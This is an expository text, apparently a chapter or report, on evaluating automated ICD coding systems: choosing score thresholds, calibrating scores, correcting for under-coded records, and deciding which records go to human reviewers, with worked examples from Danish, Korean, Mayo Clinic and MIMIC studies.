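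The extreme case is a classifier that has learned nothing about a code and gives every text the same score. Suggesting the code for every text then gives the best expected F1, however rare the code is. Lipton and colleagues found this in a system that assigned biomedical articles subject headings from a list of 26,853. They had compressed the word data to speed up training, which can erase the signal from very rare words. Setting thresholds to maximise macro-F1 gave "Humans" a threshold of 0.458 and "Platypus" one of about 0.0002. The system assigned "Platypus" to 980 articles, more than a third of the test set.

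A system that did only this one task would have an F1 close to zero and nobody would use it, but the failure is easy to miss in a macro average over thousands of headings. Maximising micro-F1 has the opposite effect on a rare heading that the model cannot recognise, because the best choice is never to suggest it. The team saw no such irregularities in the predictions for micro-F1. The scores were the same in both cases, so whether a third of the articles were given the platypus heading depended only on the choice of average.

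### One threshold or one per code

If the scores are calibrated and every code has the same error costs, the cost rule gives the same threshold for all codes. Separate thresholds make sense when the costs differ, or when the scores mean different things for different codes. Separate thresholds are also the way to maximise macro-F1, because each code's F1 has its own best threshold.

Setting a separate threshold for each code can improve a published result without changing the model. Le, Haddadan and Thieu (2025), in *ACE-ICD*, trained a classifier with extra copies of discharge summaries in which a language model had written out the acronyms. They first used a single threshold, chosen for the best micro-F1 on a development set (records set aside for such choices). On the full code list of MIMIC-III, macro-F1 was 13.2%, below the best earlier result of 14.0%. With a threshold for each code,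 it rose to 14.3%. The gain is real, but the macro-F1 comparison with the earlier model is fair only if both used the same kind of thresholds.

Most codes have too few examples for setting a threshold. Le and colleagues used a development set of 1,631 of the 52,726 summaries, and the code list has 8,922 codes. A code that occurs 100 times in the whole collection will have about three examples there, and many codes will have none.

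If a code has three examples, its measured recall can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A threshold that finds half of a code's cases on average will find all three examples by chance one time in eight. Among thousands of rare codes, hundreds of thresholds could have perfect measured recall but miss half of the cases in use.

Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the threshold that looked best on the tuning examples did so partly by chance. A very high threshold is especially misleading because it may let through only one suggestion, and if that suggestion happens to be correct, F1 looks good. They simulated the problem with a classifier whose output carried no information about the label, for which the best choice is to suggest the label for every case. Even with a million examples per run, tuning on rare labels usually led to a threshold at which the classifier suggested the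 label for only a small share of cases.

A reasonable compromise is to give each code with plenty of examples its own threshold and use one shared threshold for the rest. A group of related rare codes could also have its own threshold, which pools their examples, provided the model's scores are similarly reliable for each code.

Changing the threshold cannot help a model find a code it has not learned to recognise. The Danish model, trained on the records of 1.8 million patients, never predicted 20.1% of the three-character codes, most of them rare. Codes with fewer than 100 training examples did notably worse than the rest, while those with over 10,000 generally had an F1 above 0.6. A lower threshold would make the model suggest some of the missing codes. This helps if the model scores patients who have the disease higher than those who do not, even when all the scores are low. Otherwise,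 the added suggestions will be mostly wrong.

### A fixed number of codes

Always showing the same number of codes is simple for the user but wastes places in the list on easy entries. Take the entry "NSTEMI, DM2 w CKD, HTN", with the scores given earlier, and a second entry, "HTN". Suppose I10 scores 0.95 for the second entry and all other codes score below 0.05. The two entries have five correct codes in total.

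Suggesting three codes per entry gives six suggestions, which include three of the five correct codes. The first entry's list has I21.4 and E11.22 but also I10, which is wrong for that entry. The second entry's list has I10, which is correct there, and two wrong codes. A threshold of 0.4 also gives six suggestions, five for the first entry and one for the second, and these include all five correct codes. If scores are calibrated, taking the highest scores across all entries, as a threshold does, gives the largest expected number of correct codes for any total number of suggestions.

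A fixed list still works when the scores are badly calibrated, because it depends only on their order within an entry. It also suggests codes for a difficult entry where every score is low, which is where a coder may need help most. Designers can combine a fixed list with a threshold, for example by showing every code that scores above 0.05 but never more than ten.

Longer fixed lists run into the same rising price as lower thresholds. *ShifaMind* (2026) gives figures for several classifiers that choose from the 50 most common ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV. The best of the earlier models in that comparison, LAAT, had these results:

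| Codes shown | Precision | Recall | Correct codes per record | Wrong codes per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.654 | 0.718 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.521 | 0.850 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 0.329 | 0.950 | 4.9 | 10.1 |

The last two columns follow from the precision. The codes ranked sixth to eighth include about 2.3 wrong ones for each correct one, and those ranked ninth to fifteenth include about eight.

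In the Danish study, the top five suggestions included 91.4% of the three-character codes that people had assigned, the top ten included 95.5%, and the top 15 included 96.9%. If we guess, for illustration, that a record has three such codes on average, extending the list from five to ten suggestions would add about one correct code for every eight records, among 40 extra suggestions. For the most detailed codes, recall was 78.4% at five, 86.0% at ten and 89.2% at 15, so a longer list improves recall by nearly twice as many percentage points as it does for three-character codes. A hospital that needs only three-character codes can therefore use a shorter list than one that needs complete codes.

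### Tuned thresholds in published comparisons

Shi and colleagues tuned a threshold for F1 in 2017, but later researchers did not do so consistently, which made their results hard to compare. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023) reproduced the leading models and found that several had underperformed because of weak configurations, poorly sampled test data and insufficient evaluation. Its revised comparison used the same procedure for all the models, including threshold tuning.

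The study also found that earlier researchers had averaged macro-F1 incorrectly, which made it too low. Correcting the average doubled the score without improving the models or their thresholds. After all the corrections and tuning, every model still performed poorly on rare codes.

Since then, researchers have continued to set thresholds in different ways. Le and colleagues tuned one threshold on development data and also tried a separate threshold for each code. *ShifaMind* uses 0.5 for every model, without tuning. The paper's stated reasons are that tuning adds another choice that depends on each model's calibration, and that earlier work had documented sensitivity to thresholds as a problem for reproducibility.

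A shared threshold is easy to reproduce, but it treats models equally only if their scores mean the same thing. A model whose scores run low will miss codes at 0.5 that it would have found at 0.3, even if it ranks codes as well as other models do. For a calibrated model, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of that maximum F1. LAAT has an F1 of 0.746 at a threshold of 0.5, and a calibrated model with the same result would do better at a threshold of about 0.37 or a little higher.

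The fixed threshold does not seem to have distorted the ranking in this case. The six earlier models in the comparison rank in the same order by micro-F1 as by recall at 5 and micro-averaged ROC area, neither of which uses a threshold. Reporting such measures next to F1 is a good way to check whether a difference between models comes from the threshold.

Some newer systems have no threshold to tune. Cheng and colleagues, for example, use language models that write the codes. They split the data the same way as the 2023 comparison and report precision and recall as well as F1, so a hospital can see whether a model more often assigns wrong codes or misses correct ones, even if it cannot trade one kind of error for the other.

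### Whether recall matters more when a person checks the codes

Nuzumlalı and colleagues argue for preferring recall. They did not test this argument with coders, but the cost rule shows when it holds.

Going by the reported precision and recall, the best earlier model found 58 of every 100 reference codes and made 26 wrong suggestions. The new model found 71 and made 37 wrong suggestions, which is about 13 more correct codes for 11 more wrong ones. A coder would gain from this even if rejecting a wrong suggestion took as long as finding a missing code.

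The argument is much weaker for very low thresholds. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 added 14 wrong codes for each extra correct one, so it saves time only if finding a code takes more than 14 times as long as rejecting one. That may be true if the coder has to search a record of many pages. With a five-word diagnosis, the coder can see all the evidence at a glance and only has to search the code list to find a missing code. Nuzumlalı's team worked with discharge summaries of about 1,400 words, so their claim fits long records better than short entries.

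The choice of threshold also depends on how the coder uses the list. If the coder reads only the suggestions and never looks for missing codes, a missed code adds no coding time but stays missing from the record. Recall then matters more for data quality, even though measuring time alone would make it look less important. If the coder sometimes accepts wrong suggestions, precision affects data quality as well as reading time. Suppose a coder accepts 5% of the wrong codes in the worked example. At a threshold of 0.2, 40 wrong codes get into the records, and at 0.05, 208 do. The lower threshold offers 240 more correct codes but puts 168 more wrong ones into the data.

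The claim is therefore right as a starting point for pre-selection, where omitting a correct code from the list is usually a worse error than including a wrong one. However, higher recall does not always justify the loss of precision. The claim also does not extend to autonomous coding, because Nuzumlalı and colleagues assumed that experts would check every code.

### Low precision in practice: a Korean screening system

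People can work with very low precision if there are few suggestions and each error is important, as a hospital in South Korea shows. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System*, describe software that looks for coding errors before the hospital sends its claims. The national review agency often refuses claims because its criteria for some diagnoses, such as acute kidney injury and malnutrition, differ from the official coding guidelines. These refusals arrive 9 to 18 months after discharge. Repeated refusals also make coders cautious, so they leave out or downgrade codes that the patient's condition would justify.

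The system uses 96 fixed rules instead of a neural network. Every night it updates a table of patient data from 14 sources, and every weekday morning it emails the coders a list of cases to review. From July 2025 to June 2026, it checked 17,138 diagnoses or hospital stays and flagged 576 (3.4%). The coders confirmed 50 of these as errors, so precision was 8.7% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 11.3%).

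More than ten flags were false for each correct one, but Shin and Hwang estimate that the review took only 1 to 1.5 hours a week. That is 52 to 78 hours over the year, or roughly five to eight minutes per flag and 1 to 1.5 hours per confirmed error. This is probably a good use of time if a typical error would have led to a refused claim for a hospital stay, but it would be a poor one if most of the errors made no difference to the payment.

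The three categories of flags had very different precision:

| Category | Flags | Confirmed errors | Precision | False flags per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a condition was present on admission | 82 | 20 | 24% | 3.1 |
| Unusually expensive stays | 134 | 17 | 12.7% | 6.9 |
| Frequently refused diagnoses | 360 | 13 | 3.6% | 26.7 |

These rules produce no scores, but switching off a category has the same effect as raising a threshold. Without the category of frequently refused diagnoses, the coders would have had 216 flags instead of 576, and precision would have been 17%, but they would have missed 13 of the 50 errors. If all flags take equally long, finding each of those 13 took between two and a half and nearly four hours. Whether to keep the category depends on whether a refused claim costs more than the coders' time, which may well be true for these diagnoses.

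These figures measure only precision. Measuring recall would require looking for errors among the 16,562 cases that the rules did not flag. The coders' verdicts are also not conclusive, because the purpose is to predict what the review agency will refuse. Shin and Hwang call for a comparison with the agency's actual decisions.

### Long lists and ignored suggestions

The cost rule assumes that the fiftieth wrong suggestion of the day does as much harm as the first. Marcou and colleagues make a similar assumption in their ranking measure, RE@R. But a coder who has rejected many useless suggestions in a row may start to skim and miss the correct codes near the bottom of the list.

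Even a modest drop in coders' attention can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose that in the worked example, coders notice 95% of the correct codes on the shorter lists at a threshold of 0.2, but only 80% on the longer lists at 0.05. They would record 1,520 correct codes from the shorter lists (95% of 1,600) and 1,472 from the longer ones (80% of 1,840). Lowering the threshold would therefore raise the system's recall from 0.80 to 0.92 but reduce the recall of the codes entered in the record from 0.76 to 0.74.

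The Korean hospital's experience is only weak evidence against this objection. Its coders kept reviewing the lists for a year even though more than nine in ten flags were false, but they had only about 11 to review each week. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.05 gives six suggestions per entry, so a coder who handled 100 entries a day would see 600 suggestions, about 416 of them wrong. The number of wrong suggestions probably matters to the coder at least as much as the percentage.

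A designer can reduce the problem without giving up the extra recall by showing the codes above 0.2 at once and keeping those between 0.05 and 0.2 behind a button for coders who think something is missing. Coders then spend time on the 14 wrong codes for each correct one only in entries where they choose to look. The hospital can also record which suggestions coders accept at each position on the list. If they almost never accept the eighth code even though it is correct in a known share of entries, the list is too long for the way they work.

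## Whether a score can be read as a probability

The cost rule for thresholds treats a score as the probability that a code is correct. A sigmoid output of 0.7 can be read this way only if about 70% of the codes with that score are correct, which has to be checked against actual results.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if predictions with confidence p are right with probability p, for every value of p. For an ICD code, let y be 1 if the code is correct and 0 if it is not. The definition is then:

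P(y = 1 | score = p) = p

Few codes share exactly the same score, so researchers sort the scores into ranges, or bins, and compare each bin's average score with the share of its codes that are correct. These invented figures cover 1,000 scored codes:

| Score range | Codes | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
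| 0.67 to 1 | 250 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of predictions that were correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. All three points here are below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident. Points above it would mean the scores were too low.

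The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of codes in each bin:

ECE = 0.60 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.069

Opposite calibration errors can cancel out within a wide bin. Suppose half the codes in a bin score 0.85 and are correct 95% of the time, while the other half score 0.95 and are correct 85% of the time. The average score and the share correct are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

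### Why good ranking is not enough

Dividing every score in the table by ten would not change the order of the codes, so recall at k and the area under the ROC curve would stay the same. But codes with an average score of 0.09 would be correct 78% of the time.

A model can rank cases well and still give inaccurate probabilities. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tests a model that predicts appendicitis in children. Its ROC area was 0.982, but its calibration slope was 0.513. The slope compares predicted and observed risks on the log-odds scale, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.513, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to an actual risk of about 82%, and a predicted 5% to about 18%.

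A classifier can also be calibrated but useless. Ullah and Zhang (2024), in *Labels in Extremes*, give the example of one that always returns a label's overall frequency. If 20% of patients have hypertension, a score of 0.2 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but does not help a coder tell which patients have it.

Guo and colleagues found that large networks tend to be overconfident, which they link to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by pushing its scores closer to 0 and 1. In one of their image experiments, this phase cut the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse. However, Ullah and Zhang tested nine models on tasks with very long label lists and found that some were overconfident and others underconfident, often depending on the dataset.

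### Calibration with thousands of codes

On a long code list, nearly every code scores close to zero, and nearly all of those codes are absent. These easy cases can make the average calibration error very small. For one classifier on a collection of legal documents, Ullah and Zhang calculated an error of 0.05 over all labels but 9.25 over the five highest-scored labels (both apparently in percent). They recommend measuring calibration only on the k highest-scored labels, which are also the codes a user would see.

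Choosing the top code can itself introduce an error. Suppose a hospital has two equally common kinds of entry and the classifier gives these scores, adapted from an example by Ullah and Zhang:

| | Code A: score | Code A: share correct | Code B: score | Code B: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of entry | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second kind of entry | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both codes are calibrated, because code A is correct for 70% of all entries. But if the system shows only the highest-scored code, it shows code A only for the second kind of entry, where its score of 0.7 is too high.

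### Temperature scaling and other corrections

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score s by the same number T:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s / T))

With T = 2, a raw score of 3 gives 0.82 instead of 0.95, and a raw score of −3 gives 0.18 instead of 0.05. The order of the codes stays the same. Engineers choose T to minimise the loss on records not used in training. Guo and colleagues used the softmax version, which reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one image classifier and from 8.0% to 4.1% on a set of newsgroup posts.

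Temperature scaling is riskier when each code has its own sigmoid. A raw score of −7 gives a probability of 0.0009, but with T = 2 it gives 0.029. If 10,000 codes had that raw score for a record, the expected number of correct codes among them would rise from 9 to 293. Platt scaling avoids this by fitting a shift b as well as a multiplier a:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It maps scores to probabilities with a step function that never decreases, so a higher score cannot become a lower probability. Ullah and Zhang fitted one such function for all labels together, which brought the calibration error of the top-ranked labels close to zero without changing precision at k.

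A single correction for all codes can miss errors in individual codes. Suppose two codes score 0.6 equally often, but at that score one is correct 80% of the time and the other 40%. Together they are correct 60% of the time, so the shared correction leaves both scores at 0.6. A separate correction for each code would fix this, and could also change which code ranks first for a patient.

Separate corrections need enough examples of each code. Isotonic regression can overfit a small sample, and even Platt scaling requires estimating two parameters. Guo and colleagues also tried a correction with a parameter for every pair of classes, which raised one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. As with thresholds, a hospital could fit separate corrections for common codes and a shared one for the rest.

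### An ICD classifier trained for calibration

Gomes, Coutinho and Martins (2024), in *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings*, made calibration part of training. They first trained a transformer on MIMIC-III discharge summaries until its F1 stopped improving. They then continued with much smaller changes and used the calibration error to decide when to stop. They calculated the ECE of each code with 20 bins and averaged over codes:

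| | 50 codes | 3,681 codes |
|---|---|---|
| All codes | 0.026 | 0.0016 |
| Rarest tenth | 0.019 | 0.0002 |
| Most common tenth | 0.033 | 0.0078 |

The much smaller errors on the long list do not mean that the model was better calibrated there. The rarest tenth of its codes each occurred four to nine times in 38,401 training records, so a classifier that always scored them at zero would have about the same error. A simple baseline that read only the start of each summary had an even lower error on these codes (0.0001), although its macro-F1 over all codes was 11%, compared with 30.5% for the full model. On the most common codes, where the comparison is more informative, the full model's error was roughly half the baseline's 0.0152.

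Gomes and colleagues split each summary into overlapping chunks and gave each code its highest score from any chunk. They suspect this inflates the scores, probably because a longer record gives a wrong code more chances to score high by accident. Their model also seemed to overestimate hypertension, the most common code. Precision was 76.7% and recall 85.2%, so the model assigned the code 1.11 times as often as the human coders did (85.2/76.7). Some of that excess may be hypertension that the coders missed, as happened in the Dutch cardiology letters.

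Calibration also depends on how one chooses between trained models. Marcou and colleagues found that networks selected for the area under the precision-recall curve were slightly better calibrated than those selected for ranking quality alone.

Gomes and colleagues measured calibration against the codes in MIMIC-III, so their scores are fairly good estimates of what the hospital's coders would record, which may differ from the conditions the patients had. They conclude that automatic coding should assist trained professionals rather than replace their judgment.

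### The Danish study

The Danish study by Edin and colleagues focuses on the difference between the recorded codes and the patients' conditions. They trained a classifier with label-wise attention on 5.8 million hospital records from 1.8 million patients in eastern Denmark, covering 2006 to 2016. Its inputs were clinical notes, prescriptions and laboratory results. On 270,000 patients kept out of training, its micro-F1 was 71.8% and its recall at 10 was 95.5%.

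These averages mask large differences between specialties. F1 ranged from 53% to 91% and was higher where diagnoses have well-defined criteria. The model never predicted 20.1% of the codes. The researchers also excluded adult psychiatry, records without a discharge summary and records with more than 10,000 characters of notes, so the results do not cover some of the most complicated cases.

F1 was markedly lower for codes that usually appear as secondary diagnoses, and Edin and colleagues suspected that people had often left these codes out. Danish hospitals are paid mainly for the primary diagnosis and procedures. Medical secretaries did the coding until 2016, when doctors took it over on top of their other work. The median patient in Danish emergency departments had two codes, compared with 14 at a Boston hospital.

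The team examined three groups of secondary diagnoses by lowering the threshold:

| Condition | Recall at 0.5 | Lower threshold | Recall at lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide-related behaviour | 21.3% | 0.05 | 64.5% |
| Weight disorders | 52.8% | 0.1 | 78.6% |
| Hypertension | 61.3% | 0.1 | 86.0% |

Higher recall alone is weak evidence, since any classifier finds more cases at a lower threshold. Stronger evidence comes from the thousands of patients whom the model flagged but the coders had not coded. The researchers reviewed 50 of these patients' records for each condition and confirmed between 76% and 86% of the diagnoses. The model had detected the conditions but given many of them low scores.

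### How missing codes lower a score

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved a result that explains these low scores. Let c be the share of patients with a condition whose record has the code. If coders never add the code wrongly and omit it at random, then:

P(code recorded | text) = c × P(patient has the condition | text)

A classifier trained on the records learns the left side of this equation. If c = 0.25, a patient who certainly has the condition gets a score of 0.25, because three out of four such patients count as negative examples. A true probability of 0.5 then corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

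For a single code, under-coding leaves the patients in the same order, because it shrinks all their scores by the same factor. But a candidate list compares different codes for the same patient, and each code has its own c. A condition that the patient certainly has but coders rarely record, with a score of 0.25, will rank below a doubtful one that coders always record, with a score of 0.40. Under-coding can therefore push secondary diagnoses down the list. In the Danish test, 90% of the secondary diagnoses that people had coded were among the model's top ten, so the problem was limited, at least for those diagnoses.

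### Correcting precision for missing codes

At a threshold of 0.05, the Danish model flagged about 251 patients who had a suicide-related code and 917 who did not. Measured against the human codes, its precision was:

251 / (251 + 917) = 21%

The reviewers confirmed 86% of the uncoded cases they checked. If that share holds for all 917, about 789 were real, and the corrected precision is:

(251 + 789) / (251 + 917) = 89%

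If m is the measured precision and v is the share of apparent false positives that are in fact correct, the corrected precision is m + (1 − m) × v. This assumes that the recorded codes are correct.

The 86% comes from only 50 records, of which 43 were confirmed. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 93%, which puts the corrected precision between 79% and 95%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. The team's review software highlighted the words behind each prediction, which may have made reviewers more likely to agree with the model.

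The paper also gives two different ranges for the share of cases that reviewers confirmed across the three conditions, 76% to 86% in the abstract and discussion but 66% to 72% in the introduction. Using the lower range for the suicide-related codes gives a corrected precision of 73% to 78%. That is still far above 21%, so the main finding holds, but the exact figure is uncertain.

Two of the researchers, Joakim Edin and Lars Maaløe, work for Corti, a company that sells medical coding software, and Maaløe also owns shares in it. Corti has used the result in its marketing. The Next Web's *Corti’s new Symphony AI beats OpenAI and Anthropic on medical coding* (2026) repeats the company's claim that its system identified three times as many suicide attempts as coders had recorded. That fits the study's figures, since a recall of 64.5% implies about 389 coded cases, and adding the estimated 789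 uncoded ones gives 1,178. But the product, Symphony, uses four AI agents in sequence, unlike the classifier in the study, so the study did not test it.

Correcting recall is harder because nobody knows how many cases both the coders and the model missed. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (Claesen, 2015) shows that the usual accuracy measures can all be estimated from the share of real cases among uncoded patients, if the coded cases are a random sample of all cases.

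### When omissions are not random

The omissions in the Danish data do not appear to have been random. Of the roughly 1,040 real suicide-related cases that the model found, 251 had a code, so c is about 0.24. If every case had the same chance of being coded, no calibrated score could exceed 0.24, yet 21.3% of the coded cases scored above 0.5. Most likely, coders recorded some kinds of case much more reliably than others, and the model learned the difference.

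*Validity and Predictors of Medical Claims Coding* (Kuti, Richard and colleagues, 2026) shows such a pattern by comparing obesity codes with the measured body mass index (BMI) of 2.2 million US patients. Obesity codes were right 95.6% of the time, but only 39.4% of patients with obesity had one within 60 days of the measurement. Within six months, 54% had one. The six-month share was 44% for patients with a BMI of 30 to 34.9, 74% for those with a BMI of 40 or more, and 88% for those taking weight-loss medication.

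A classifier trained on these codes would learn a score of about 0.44 for the first BMI group and 0.74 for the second, although all these patients have obesity by definition. Dividing both scores by the overall c of 0.54 gives 0.81 and 1.37. The first is still too low, and the second is above 1, so it cannot be a probability. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that methods for handling biased omissions need either an estimate of each case's chance of being coded or restrictive assumptions about how omissions happen. The paper proposes a more general assumption, but a hospital would still have to check that this assumption fits its own coders.

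### Low scores with other causes

A code can score low even when the patient has the condition. The Danish model missed about a third of the 7,454 coded cases of heart failure, and 1,312 of them scored below 0.2. Edin and colleagues read 50 of these low-scoring records and found clear evidence of heart failure in only 19. The text of the other 31 did not support the code, although the code may well have been right.

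Where notes routinely had such gaps, the model learned to predict a specialty's usual codes from administrative details. A score of 0.8 may then mean mostly that the patient was in a ward where coders often use that code. Such a score can be well calibrated in that hospital but give little information about the individual patient.

For unspecified diabetes (E14), a low score was often appropriate. Danish hospitals receive the same payment for every diabetes code, so coders had little reason to look for the type. The model's code matched theirs in only 314 of 926 cases. The team reviewed 50 cases in which the model had predicted a specific type instead. In 37 of them, the record explicitly stated the type, usually once in a long note. In the rest, the model had inferred type 2 from a prescription for metformin.

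### How calibration breaks later

Guo and colleagues assume that the records used for calibration come from the same distribution as those the system will be used on. This assumption can fail when the system is moved to another hospital. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in intensive care. After Platt scaling, its calibration slope was between 0.90 and 0.98 on test patients from the same database, but 0.72 on patients from another. At that slope, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 83%.

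Coding scores probably transfer between hospitals less well than predictions of death, because death is recorded in much the same way everywhere, while ICD codes also depend on local habits. A model calibrated at the Boston hospital, with 14 codes per emergency patient, would greatly overestimate how many codes Danish staff would record.

Coding habits also change within a country. *Evidence for the low recording of weight status and lifestyle risk factors* (Søgaard, Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, 2015) covers 56.7 million Danish hospital contacts. Between 1999 and 2012, obesity codes rose 30-fold, from 0.26 to 8.02 per 1,000 contacts. Obesity cannot have increased nearly that much. A classifier calibrated on the 1999 records would have greatly underestimated the probability that staff would code obesity in 2012, even if it recognised every patient who had it.

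A new payment rule could cause a similar change much faster. If Danish hospitals began to receive money for suicide-related codes and coders recorded 60% of cases instead of 24%, a score of 0.24 would be too low by a factor of 2.5. New coding rules can be more abrupt still, because a classifier trained before the change has no basis for scoring newly added codes.

### Recalibration without reliable codes

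Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all fit the scores to reference codes. If those codes omit about three quarters of the suicide-related cases, a successful recalibration would give a score of 0.24 to a case that is certainly suicide-related. The reliability diagram would still look perfect, because the codes used to draw it have the same omissions.

A hospital can find out whether this is a problem by having people check a sample. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) does this for a model that reads police reports of car crashes. It compares the model's probabilities with the fields that police had coded and with 2,416 human judgments, weighted to represent the same population of reports. The model's calibration looked about the same in both comparisons, so the coded fields seem to have been an adequate reference there. The Danish reviews suggest that coded secondary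 diagnoses are not.

The sample has to include low-scoring records, and checking enough of them takes a lot of work. Suppose a code scores above the threshold for 200 of 10,000 patients. Reviewers check 100 of these and find 80 real cases, then check 100 of the other 9,800 and find one. The best estimate is 160 real cases above the threshold and 98 below it, for a recall of 62%. But finding one case in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 5.4%, or 17 to 534 missed patients, so recall could be between 23% and 90%.

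Doing this for every code is unrealistic. Estimating a single share near 86% to within five percentage points takes about 185 reviews, so 1,000 codes would need about 185,000. Edin and colleagues likewise consider it impractical to tune thousands of thresholds by hand, especially since retraining the model would mean starting again.

They suggest using synthetic records with known diagnoses. These would have complete codes, but scores calibrated on them would be reliable only if the artificial notes resembled real ones and each condition was as common as in the hospital. They also suggest methods that rely less on human codes, and smaller sets of real records that experts have coded carefully. A hospital could use an expert-coded set to calibrate scores first for the few codes where omissions do the most harm, such as those for suicide attempts, and use the remaining scores only for ranking.

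## Separating cases that need review from those that do not

A hospital can let software code some records without human review and send the rest to people to check, which researchers call selective classification. The threshold on each code's score still determines which codes the system suggests. A second threshold, on the system's confidence in the whole record, determines whether a person has to check them.

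Two figures describe how well this works: the share of records that the system handles alone, and the error rate within that share. Suppose a system codes 1,000 diagnosis entries and gets 150 of them wrong (all numbers invented):

| Confidence threshold | Handled alone | Wrong among these | Error rate | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 80 | 8.9% | 100 |
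| 0.8 | 700 | 19 | 2.7% | 300 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 500 |

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) also reports that, at a threshold of 0.8, review reduces the number of accepted errors from 150 to 19, or by 87%. But reviewing a random 30% of entries would remove about 30% of the errors and leave the error rate among the rest at 15%, so a confidence score is useful only if it lowers that rate.

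*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) gives an example of an informative confidence score, although its system diagnoses faults in networked devices, not patients. The error rate was 8.2% on all cases, 3.2% on the most confident 80% and 0.9% on the most confident half. The benefit of withholding more cases shrank quickly. The paper's error rates imply that about a third of the least confident tenth of cases were wrong, compared with about one in 20 of the additional cases withheld when the share kept fell from 70% to 50%.

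The best threshold depends on how much a review costs compared with an uncorrected error. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 sends 200 more entries to reviewers, 14 of them wrong. This is worthwhile only if an uncorrected error costs more than about 14 reviews. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) derives a general break-even cost of this kind that allows for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers corrected only 80% of the wrong entries, each correction would take about 18 reviews.

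### Confidence in a whole record

A record is right only if every suggested code is correct and no correct code is missing. If the scores are calibrated and the decisions are independent, the chance of this is the product of the chances that each decision is right. With the scores given earlier for "NSTEMI, DM2 w CKD, HTN" and a threshold of 0.5, it is:

0.97 × 0.91 × 0.74 × 0.62 × 0.59 × 0.67 ≈ 0.16

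The last two factors are for I12.9 and E11.9, which the system left out. The entry would go to a person, who could replace I10 with I12.9.

Coding decisions are not independent (I10 and I12.9, for example, exclude each other), so it is safer to calibrate the confidence of the whole record directly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes this for software that reads financial documents, where the confidence should be the probability that all the critical facts are correct. A hospital could do the same by recording whether the complete set of codes was right for each record in a checked set.

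Another option is to train a separate network to predict errors. Shaalan, Dokumentov and colleagues (2020) did this in *Ensemble model for pre-discharge icd10 coding prediction*, using 588,932 inpatient records from a hospital in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Their main system predicted three-character codes from prescriptions, laboratory tests, radiology reports and admission details. Its average precision was 0.73 on all inpatients, 0.85 on the most confident half and 0.97 on the most confident 3%. The second network clearly found easier records, but average precision measures how well the system ranks codes, not how many of those records it would have coded correctly on its own.

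### Two early systems for short diagnoses

The Mayo Clinic in the United States was using selective classification for diagnosis text two decades ago. Pakhomov, Buntrock and Chute (2006), in *Automating the Assignment of Diagnosis Codes to Patient Encounters*, describe a system built on 22 million entries that people had already coded. It had three levels of certainty, which depended on how it had found the code:

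| How the system found the code | Share of entries | Macro-averaged result | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a frequent earlier entry | 48% | F1 of 98.2% | No |
| Match with an infrequent earlier entry | 34% | F1 of 93.1% | Yes |
| Naïve Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 18% | 58.5% | Yes |

A common entry such as "HTN" would probably have matched a frequent example, while a long, unusual combination of diagnoses would have gone to a person for review.

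After the clinic introduced the system, its manual coding staff fell from 34 coders to seven verifiers. Leaving 48% of entries unreviewed would have reduced the staff needed only to about 18, assuming that every entry took equally long to code and the workload stayed the same. Checking a suggested code was therefore probably much faster than finding one, unless the clinic also made other changes. Few studies of automatic coding report any effect on staffing, so this is valuable evidence. However, the 98.2% depends on a very large archive of entries written in the same clinic's style.

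*A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* (Ning, Yu and Zhang, 2016) used a published reference list of more than 22,000 standard Chinese diagnoses and their codes instead of a hospital's own archive. For each new diagnosis, the system chose the most similar of 262 broad sections, then a three-character category within that section, then a four-character code. For "acute gastritis", it chose K20–K31, then K29, then K29.1.

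This stepwise search avoided some misleading matches. "Auricular neuralgia", or ear pain, belongs under H92.0 (earache), but a search of all codes at once returned G58.0 because its description included "intercostal neuralgia". Starting with the broad sections led the system to diseases of the ear.

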